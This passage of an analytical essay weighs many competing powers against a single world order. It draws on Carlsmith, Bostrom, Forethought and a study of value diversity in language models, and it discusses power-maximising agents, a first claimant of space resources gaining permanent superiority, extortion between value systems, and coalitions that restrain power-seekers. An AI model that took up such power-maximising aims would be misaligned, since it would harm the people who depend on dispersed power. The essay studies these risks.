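Carlsmith suggests that a world of power-maximisers might be less bleak than this. They would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and deal with clever rivals, so they would probably be very intelligent and keep learning. If any capable mind that can examine itself and model the world is conscious, which Carlsmith regards as an open question, then competition that rewards these abilities would also preserve consciousness. Someone at his talk objected that a power-maximiser might release a mindless blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith replied that this would work less well against intelligent opponents.

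Bostrom's outsourcers show how consciousness might become separated from useful abilities. A microbe can acquire a useful gene without the rest of the genome it came from, and an upload might hire a planning module without whatever made the original planner conscious. Carlsmith's hope is therefore more plausible if whole minds compete than if parts of minds do. If consciousness isn't linked to anything useful, directional selection would tend to remove it if it used even a little energy that a rival could save. Otherwise it would be neutral and could last a very long time in a large population.

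Carlsmith is less hopeful about some other good things. Pleasure may come from getting what one wants, but he is less sure of this link. Competition might reward cooperation, but not necessarily kindness to the weak. The general worry is that when agents put enormous effort into one goal, things that used to accompany it may no longer do so.

A power-maximising world might still be varied in some ways. Carlsmith points out that agents may have no single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. Strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. When A becomes common, C has more opponents it can beat, so C grows and A declines. Such cycles can keep several strategies in existence, and new forms might keep appearing as agents adapt to one another. If differently built minds feel different things, these new forms could also bring new kinds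 of experience. But A, B and C could all want power for its own sake, so the cycle gives no reason to expect terminal values to stay varied.

### Different nationalities, similar answers

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, measured how far different labels can go with similar values in today's AI systems. They tested 18 language models. Each model played five agents with different national identities (Brazilian, Chinese, Mexican, Nigerian and New Zealander), and each agent answered 223 questions from the World Values Survey. Xu and colleagues calculated the distance between two agents as

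√(Σ (x_k − y_k)²) / √(Σ Δ_k²)

Here x_k and y_k are the agents' answers to question k, and Δ_k is the largest possible gap between two answers to that question. Diversity is the average distance over all pairs of agents, on a scale from 0 to 100. If every question had four possible answers and two agents were always one step apart, their distance would be 33.

The most common answers in the five real countries score 44.07, higher than any model scored. The most diverse model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 36.12, and the least diverse scored 20.44. Some of this diversity is random, because the nine models that Xu and colleagues checked still scored between 4.57 and 15.21 when all five agents had the same nationality.

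They also measured *alignment*, meaning how close each agent's answers were to the most common ones in its assigned country. Alignment and diversity were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.12), although with only 18 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.56 to 0.37. Grok 3's agents, for instance, were well aligned but similar to one another. This can happen when agents give averaged answers. If one country answers 1 and another answers 3, two agents that both answer 2 are each only one step away from their country's answer, but their answers are identical.

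Using different models for different nationalities increased diversity only a little. Xu and colleagues tried all 1.89 million combinations, and the most diverse scored 1.65 points more than the best single model. In another test, they showed each agent the others' answers before it answered again. Diversity fell by an average of 1.27 points after one round, and no system returned to its original level within five rounds.

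Competition caused none of this, since no agent in the study gained resources, left copies or disappeared because of its answers. The low initial diversity probably comes from the models' shared training, and the further loss from social exposure, since the agents moved towards one another's answers. The study shows that agents with different labels can have rather similar values, but it is not evidence about selection. The comparison with humans is rough, because each human figure summarises a large population while each agent's answer is a single sample. Answers given in a national role may also be weak evidence of what, if anything, a model would pursue for its own sake.

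### How to detect uniform values

Surface variety is most likely to mislead an observer when separate niches preserve different designs and customs, but the same values have a small advantage in every niche. The convergence in values is even harder to see if it happens in many lineages at once, or if agents with different goals behave alike while they compete.

To detect it, an observer would have to measure values separately from designs and customs, within each niche. Worldwide totals can show the opposite trend. Suppose the seabed and the mountains each start with 1,000 agents, and power-maximisers make up 10% of those on the seabed and 90% of those in the mountains. Later, the seabed has 10,000 agents, 20% of them power-maximisers, and the mountains still have 1,000, 95% of them power-maximisers. The power-maximisers' share has risen in both niches but fallen worldwide from 50% to 27%,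 because the niche where they were rare has grown tenfold.

The observer would also need measurements from different times. With a 1% advantage, the number of power-maximisers per gardener takes about 70 periods to double. If the two groups start out equal, the power-maximisers' share is 51.2% after five periods and 67% after 70. In a survey of 1,000 agents, the observer could not reliably distinguish the first share from 50% but could easily distinguish the second. The observer could estimate the selection gradient on values by comparing growth rates among agents of the same design in the same niche, and so find the trend long before the gardeners became rare.

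Xu and colleagues' check for random variation suggests another test. An observer could measure how much answers differ among copies of an agent given the same label, then compare this with how much they differ among copies given different labels. If the amounts are similar, the labels have little effect on the answers. Either way, the answers might not reflect terminal values, which are easier to observe once competition eases.

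There is no comparable test for experiences. If we suspected that a society was turning into Bostrom's outsourcers, we could check whether its agents still modelled themselves or had handed that function to outside modules. We would then know whether the kind of link Carlsmith has in mind could still be intact, but not whether anyone was conscious or how varied their experiences were.

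## Which kind each argument for multipolarity needs

People who prefer many competing powers to one may fear tyranny, mistaken values, machines that all fail at once, or a monotonous universe. Each of these worries concerns a different kind of diversity. Some arguments for multipolarity need no diversity. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, for example, points out that several powers already hold weapons that could destroy civilisation, and warns that if one project seemed about to take over the world, its rivals might attack first. This reason not to attempt a takeover would apply even if the rivals had identical machines, aims and customs.

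### Checks on power

Rivals can stop one another from abusing power, but only if they don't all want to commit the same abuse. In December 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, distinguished between commonality of agency and commonality of motive. An army has common agency because one general directs it. Ten landowners who each decide alone to evict their tenants have only a common motive. Dividing a world state into ten independent powers removes common agency, but the ten may still have a common motive.

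Suppose six of the ten must cooperate to seize a minority's land, and each has a 30% chance of wanting to. If their reasons are unrelated, there is a 4.7% chance that at least six will want to. If they share a single motive, so that either all ten want to or none do, the chance is 30%, the same as under one ruler with a 30% chance of wanting the land.

James Madison relied on differing motives in *Federalist 10*, which he published in November 1787 to defend the proposed American constitution. He listed landed, manufacturing, mercantile and moneyed interests. A larger republic would contain more such interests, he argued, so a majority would be less likely to share a reason to oppress everyone else. He added that even if a majority did share one, its members would find it harder to discover their strength and act together.

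Agents can have conflicting motives even if they have the same kind of terminal value. Two kings who both want to rule the world are enemies because each wants the throne for himself, whereas two paperclip maximisers who don't care who makes the paperclips are natural allies. Competition could therefore select for power-maximising values everywhere and still leave rivals who restrain one another, as long as each wants power for itself. But they would have little reason to protect anyone too weak to be a useful ally, and might agree to divide the weak among themselves. Protecting the weak requires at least some strong powers to want something other than their own power.

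Competition may also fail to keep the powers separate. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that whoever first claims the solar system's unowned resources could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority. The energy available there might be a billion times what the Earth receives from the sun, enough to outgrow every rival without a war. Rules on claiming these resources could prevent this, but they would limit competition.

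### Insurance against the wrong values

If one power fixed the world's values and chose badly, nobody could correct the mistake. With many value systems, someone is more likely to be pursuing the right values. This argument needs diverse terminal values, and the holders of each must keep enough resources to achieve something.

Suppose there are three value systems and only one is correct. The world is worth 1 if the correct system controls all resources and 0 if it controls none. In between, value might rise in proportion to the correct system's share, or with the square root of that share, in which case the first resources add the most value.

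| Who controls the resources | Average value, if proportional | Average value, if square root |
|---|---|---|
| One system, chosen by a fair lottery | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| All three, in equal shares | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| The correct system has 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| One has 98% and the others 1% each, and any of them may be correct | 0.33 | 0.40 |

If value is proportional to the correct system's share, equal shares are no better on average than a lottery over singletons, because they replace a one-in-three chance of everything with a guaranteed third. That only helps people who dislike the gamble. If value grows with the square root of the share, equal shares are much better than the lottery, and even an unequal division is better as long as the correct system gets more than one ninth.

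The last two rows show two ways that selection could spoil the insurance. If success has nothing to do with being right, the correct system is as likely to win as any other, and selection only moves the world back towards a lottery. The result is far worse if being right is a handicap, as Carlsmith's doubts about the strategy-stealing assumption suggest it could be.

Another argument is that selection favours altruists. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), people who care about others impartially may save more, because they can help more people later. At a 5% annual return, someone who reinvests 90% of the return will, after a century, have about seven times as much as someone who started with the same amount and reinvested half. But patience helps any long-term aim, including owning as many galaxies as possible.

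### What trade between value systems changes

These calculations assume that each system uses only its own resources. Forethought is more hopeful about *moral trade*, in which people make exchanges partly to improve the world as they see it. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, and both will think the world has improved.

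In Forethought's main example, one group wants a pleasant, familiar kind of utopia and another wants as much welfare as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy within reach, both get nearly everything they want.

Suppose each of the three systems begins with a third of the Milky Way and a third of everything else. One cares only about the Milky Way, so it swaps its distant galaxies for the others' shares of the Milky Way. If that system is correct, the world is worth almost 1 after the trade. If one of the others is correct, and value is proportional to resources, the world's value rises from a third to about a half.

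The remaining two systems could gain more by creating what Forethought calls a *hybrid good*. Suppose one wants bliss, the other wants wisdom, and minds can be created with 90% of the greatest possible amount of each. If the two systems pooled their resources, each could achieve about 0.9.

Trade can sometimes achieve much of what a value system favours even after selection has nearly eliminated it. Suppose the lovers of bliss are right but own only 1% of resources, while the lovers of wisdom own 98%. If making the wise minds 90% as blissful as possible takes half a per cent more resources, the minority can cover that with about half of what it owns. The value of the world then rises from 0.01 to nearly 0.9. Forethought expects something similar with digital minds, where a minority that cares about their welfare might pay an indifferent majority to improve it.

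All this depends on finding compromises in which each side gives up little, and Forethought doubts that there will be many between systems whose goals always call for more resources, used in very specific ways. Similar values can make trade harder. Two people who worship different gods may agree that worship matters most, but no act of worship serves both gods, and each might strike a better bargain with an environmentalist. Trade therefore depends on how much values differ as well as how many there are. Growing wealth may also reduce the opportunities for trade, because once people have met their easily satisfied wants, they spend more on those that can never be fully satisfied.

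Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Suppose carrying out threats does ten times as much harm as the same resources could do good. Spending 5% of all resources this way would cancel more than half of the good done by the other 95%. People with the right values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

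In a singleton run by a few people, by contrast, there may be no one to bargain for the correct view. If one person in a thousand holds that view, a random group of ten rulers has about a 1% chance of including someone who does, while a random group of ten thousand almost certainly includes at least one. This is a good reason to spread power widely at the start. It also favours protecting everyone's initial share, and it gives no reason to let competition redistribute resources afterwards.

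### Moral discovery

The insurance argument assumes that someone already has the right values. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people still have much to learn about how to live, and should be free to try "experiments in living" whose results others can see. Mill's argument needs diverse cultures, or at least diverse ways of life. Different terminal values help but aren't essential, since two communities that both want happy children can learn from each other's ways of raising them.

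People learn little from experiments in living unless they can compare the results. They need honest reports of how others live, time to judge them, and the freedom to imitate what they admire. Competition instead favors the communities that grow fastest. Suppose members of one community rate their lives 9 out of 10 and its economy grows by 1% a year, while members of another rate theirs 6 and its economy grows by 2%. A visitor might recommend the first community, but at these growth rates the second will eventually own nearly all the wealth.

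Powerful neighbours can also stop an experiment early. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. They may be right, but the government's power explains the change better than anything people learned from the experiment. Outside force can also stop practices that deserve to end, as when British pressure helped to end the slave trade in many countries.

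Some mistakes would go unnoticed even if people could freely compare communities. Many past reforms succeeded because the people who suffered protested, but Forethought notes that chickens can't organise a strike. Future designers could build digital minds that never complain about servitude. A community that kept such minds as servants would then look happy to every visitor.

Mill credited Europe's progress to its diversity of character and culture, but he thought Europeans were becoming more alike, partly because commerce had opened every ambition to general competition. A single liberal state could allow his experiments, though other independent states would give people somewhere to go if it stopped allowing them. Hanson also wants many cultures, but he relies on survival to decide between them, and a culture can survive without being worth having.

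### Living with people who will never agree

Another argument for having many centres of power is that people will go on disagreeing whatever they learn. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the *Axiom of Rational Convergence*, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually agree on one set of beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They ask how people can live together if disagreement is permanent.

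Their answer is to treat society as a patchwork quilt, an image taken from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Communities keep their own norms, and shared institutions such as courts, legislatures and property rules hold them together. People don't have to approve of these institutions for the same reasons, or at all. A losing party may obey a judge because it accepts the procedure, because it fears the police, or out of habit. People who behave alike can therefore hold very different values, which is the opposite of surface variety.

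Leibo and colleagues apply this to AI systems, which they think should follow the norms of the setting they work in. They propose four principles:

- AI systems should have information about their setting, such as the local customs and the roles of the people involved.
- Communities should be able to adapt the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- The systems should keep adjusting to approval and disapproval as norms change.
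- Several overlapping authorities, from users to regulators, should share control over what counts as appropriate.

When Leibo and colleagues posted a version of their paper on a forum, a commenter objected that they misdescribe their opponents. Many people who work on AI safety think values can be anything and rational agents need not agree about them. The commenter cited *coherent extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The commenter said such an AI would act only where human values already cohere and would not force them to agree.

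One of the authors replied that social conventions and institutions shape people's values, so a theory should not treat those values as fixed from the start. People also can't easily tell which of their moral rules other cultures share. Whoever built the AI would have to judge where human values cohere, and to someone from another culture that judgement could look just like imposing agreement.

The commenter seems right that the axiom is less common than the essay suggests. The reply identifies a practical problem with the proposal, but the quilt shares it, because someone must decide which rules bind every community. Leibo and colleagues accept some common rules, such as those against war crimes, and describe them as principles that particular political systems defend for practical reasons. Another commenter could not reconcile the quilt with the conviction that some customs are atrocities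 that outsiders should oppose.

There are reasons to expect lasting disagreement even without the essay's stronger claim that standards of evidence are cultural. Forethought argues that if there is an objective moral truth, it may seem so alien that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If there is none, there is little reason to expect people who begin with different intuitions and resolve conflicts between them differently to reach the same views. People may agree today only because they have reflected so little. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart.

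This argument starts from the fact that people have different cultures and terminal values, and concerns how to manage those differences. Unlike the insurance argument, it doesn't need competition to preserve anything. If selection made everyone agree, the problem would disappear, and so would this reason for having many centres of power. As long as people disagree, competition alone won't provide the institutions they need. Leibo and colleagues think the greatest danger is that one group will grow large enough to dominate the others, and they want institutions that can monitor and penalise any group that tries.

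### Resilience and problem-solving

Protection against shared faults needs diverse designs, and so does the kind of teamwork that Hong and Page modelled. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists single points of failure among the dangers of a world with one power, since a central system is vulnerable to accidents and attracts attackers. But ten powers that bought the same system would all share its faults.

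The post offers seL4, a small operating-system core, as a model of decentralised security. Each program can use only the memory it has explicit permission to use, so an attacker who breaks into one program can't easily reach the others. This isolation is valuable, but it is different from diversity of design. If the isolated programs were all copies of one faulty program, an attacker could break into each of them in the same way.

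The post also argues that many independent organisations will find more flaws in AI systems than one organisation could. Suppose each of ten teams has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw. If they search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 89%. If they all use the same method and so succeed or fail together, the chance is still 20%. A rival that finds a flaw may also prefer to exploit it rather than disclose it. The post proposes requiring the US National Security Agency to disclose the flaws it knows of in American companies' systems, which suggests that competition alone doesn't produce enough disclosure.

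Competition is more likely to supply this kind of diversity than the others these arguments need. But resilience doesn't require rival powers, since one owner can buy several designs. And rivals under pressure to cut costs may all choose the cheapest design.

### Variety as a good in itself

If variety matters for its own sake, as it does on the Saturation View, the relevant kind is diversity of experiences. Competition doesn't reward new experiences as such, so they would have to come from something it does reward, such as new kinds of mind.

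Forethought gives a reason to doubt that people free to pursue their own happiness would discover new experiences for themselves. The best experiences may be possible only for minds very unlike ours, much as a bat couldn't know what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. In that case, nobody would have a self-interested reason to create them, so someone would have to want them to exist for another being's sake.

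In Forethought's example of two book owners, Alice wants as many books as possible and Bob wants to be well read, so Alice will probably end up with far more books. The example suggests that a power that uses unusual minds only for profit will create no more than it needs, and will replace them if something cheaper can do the same work.

### Could a singleton supply the variety?

A singleton that valued diversity could provide much of it deliberately. It could order several designs for every important machine. It could also give each value system a permanent share of resources, so that a system would no longer lose its place by growing more slowly. These shares would protect against moral error better than unrestricted competition would if the singleton honored them, but no outside power could force it to.

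A single world order could not provide an external check on itself. Separate courts and a divided legislature would help, but they would still be part of that order, and it would have no neighbours to replace it if it failed.

Planned variety in cultures and values raises a further problem, because it may leave the planners with too much control. In an essay on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, Carlsmith discusses Lewis's fear that one generation, whom Lewis called "the conditioners", would have enough scientific power to choose the values of all later ones. Lewis compared earlier teachers, who passed on a morality they also obeyed, to old birds teaching young birds to fly. The conditioners would be more like poultry-keepers, who shape their birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. If a singleton created a hundred different moralities, values would be diverse, but the singleton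 would have chosen all of them.

Carlsmith finds parts of the book philosophically careless but takes the worry seriously. He adds that even a worldwide democratic process would involve very few people compared with the people whose values it might determine. Multipolarity doesn't solve this, because if each of ten powers could design its descendants' values, there would be ten groups of conditioners.

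### Bostrom's case for global coordination

Bostrom's main concern is that unrestricted competition may eliminate what people value. He calls agents that keep consciousness and enjoy things for their own sake *eudaemonic*, and considers two ways to protect them.

The first is to prevent their less scrupulous competitors from arising. Even if minds copied themselves perfectly, dangerous motives might emerge as they grew, learned or combined their parts. Some people alive today would probably give up leisure and outsource their thinking if that helped them multiply. Stopping every such change might require a society where nobody could experiment or improve themselves, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself.

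The second is to change what succeeds, for example through the taxes and subsidies for conscious minds described earlier. Bostrom wants to restrain only those agents that would reduce the room available to eudaemonic life. Robots that feel nothing could own property and still benefit everyone by increasing the total supply of resources.

Ordinary markets may not provide this protection. Property rights can fail, and people's descendants can lose their values. Many people might also want eudaemonic life to survive but leave others to pay for it. Suppose a million people would each gain 100 units if a fund succeeded in protecting it, and each one-unit contribution raises the chance of success by one in a million. A contributor gives up one unit for an expected personal gain of 0.0001 units. Nobody acting from self-interest would contribute, although everyone would be far better off if everyone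 did.

A country could make its own citizens contribute. But Bostrom thinks it might abandon the policy long before it lost any ground if it expected less restrained rivals to outgrow it, as with the taxed economy in the earlier example. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. Even a war between shifting alliances might end in a singleton if the winners could bind themselves permanently to their side, so he would prefer to reach that result without the war.

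His singleton could be quite minimal. He counts a stable alliance of leading powers as one, and even a widely shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. A singleton could permit new ways of life and intervene only if they became dangerous. It would need to change the rewards of competition for everyone and be secure against overthrow from within.

### Is protected pluralism still multipolar?

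The most attractive compromise is to allow many value systems and restrict only the power-maximising ones. When a questioner proposed roughly this at Carlsmith's talk, Carlsmith replied that it could work if only a narrow range of values had an unfair advantage, but that we would first have to consider every other way the strategy-stealing assumption might fail. For instance, carelessness can be an advantage whatever an agent's values. Agents also won't divide neatly into power-maximisers and the rest, because those who begin to value power a little for its own sake may already be gaining an advantage over the others.

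Whether the result is multipolar depends on who enforces the restriction. If a permanent coalition can overrule any member, it has decisive power over the rest, and the world is effectively a singleton, as with Bostrom's stable alliance. But different coalitions could enforce the restriction at different times. Suppose that stopping a power takes 70% of the world's resources, and that different groups reach this total on different issues. The powers that unite against a power-maximiser might then be unable to agree on anything else. No fixed coalition would rule, so the world would still be multipolar, for much the reason Madison gave.

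Such an arrangement would have to act early. If power-maximisers begin with 10% of all resources and grow 1% faster per period than everyone else, they will own more than 30% after about 136 periods, and the others could no longer stop them. The powers would also have to agree on who counted as a power-maximiser, and rivals would be tempted to accuse one another of being one. Making the coalition permanent would help it act early but would sacrifice multipolarity.

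Carlsmith compares such control to Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who argue for control tend to imagine their favourite version, but may instead get a regime that behaves like a guild, keeping newcomers out while it grows incompetent. Control might not be possible, because selection happens at many levels at once.

How much risk is worth taking depends on how bad unrestricted competition would be. A commenter on the forum version of Carlsmith's talk guessed that doing nothing about power-maximisers would lose about 20% of the future's value, but accepted that serious measures would be necessary if attackers had the advantage in space. Suppose that control preserves all the value when it works and none when it fails. On the commenter's figure, control is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 80%. If doing nothing would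 lose 90% of the value, a chance above 10% would be enough. Nobody has good evidence for either figure. A reversible regime would be easier to justify than a permanent one.

The table sets out what each argument needs and how far competition or a singleton could supply it.

| Argument | What it needs | Would unguided competition supply it? | Could a singleton supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on power | Independent powers with conflicting motives | Partly: strong powers may restrain each other until one wins, but need not protect the weak | Only internal checks |
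| Insurance against moral error | Terminal values with lasting shares of resources | Only if no value system has a lasting advantage | Yes, if it keeps its promises |
| Moral discovery | Different cultures, and the freedom to compare them | Unreliably: it rewards growth and encourages copying | Yes, if it leaves people free to experiment |
| Coexistence despite disagreement | Institutions for cultures and terminal values that already differ | No: it doesn't provide the institutions | Yes, if communities accept its rules |
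| Resilience and problem-solving | Agent designs that fail or search differently | Often, where resources vary and designs are hard to copy | Yes |
| Variety as a good in itself | Many types of experience | Unknown, and only as a side effect | Perhaps, if it could recognise them |
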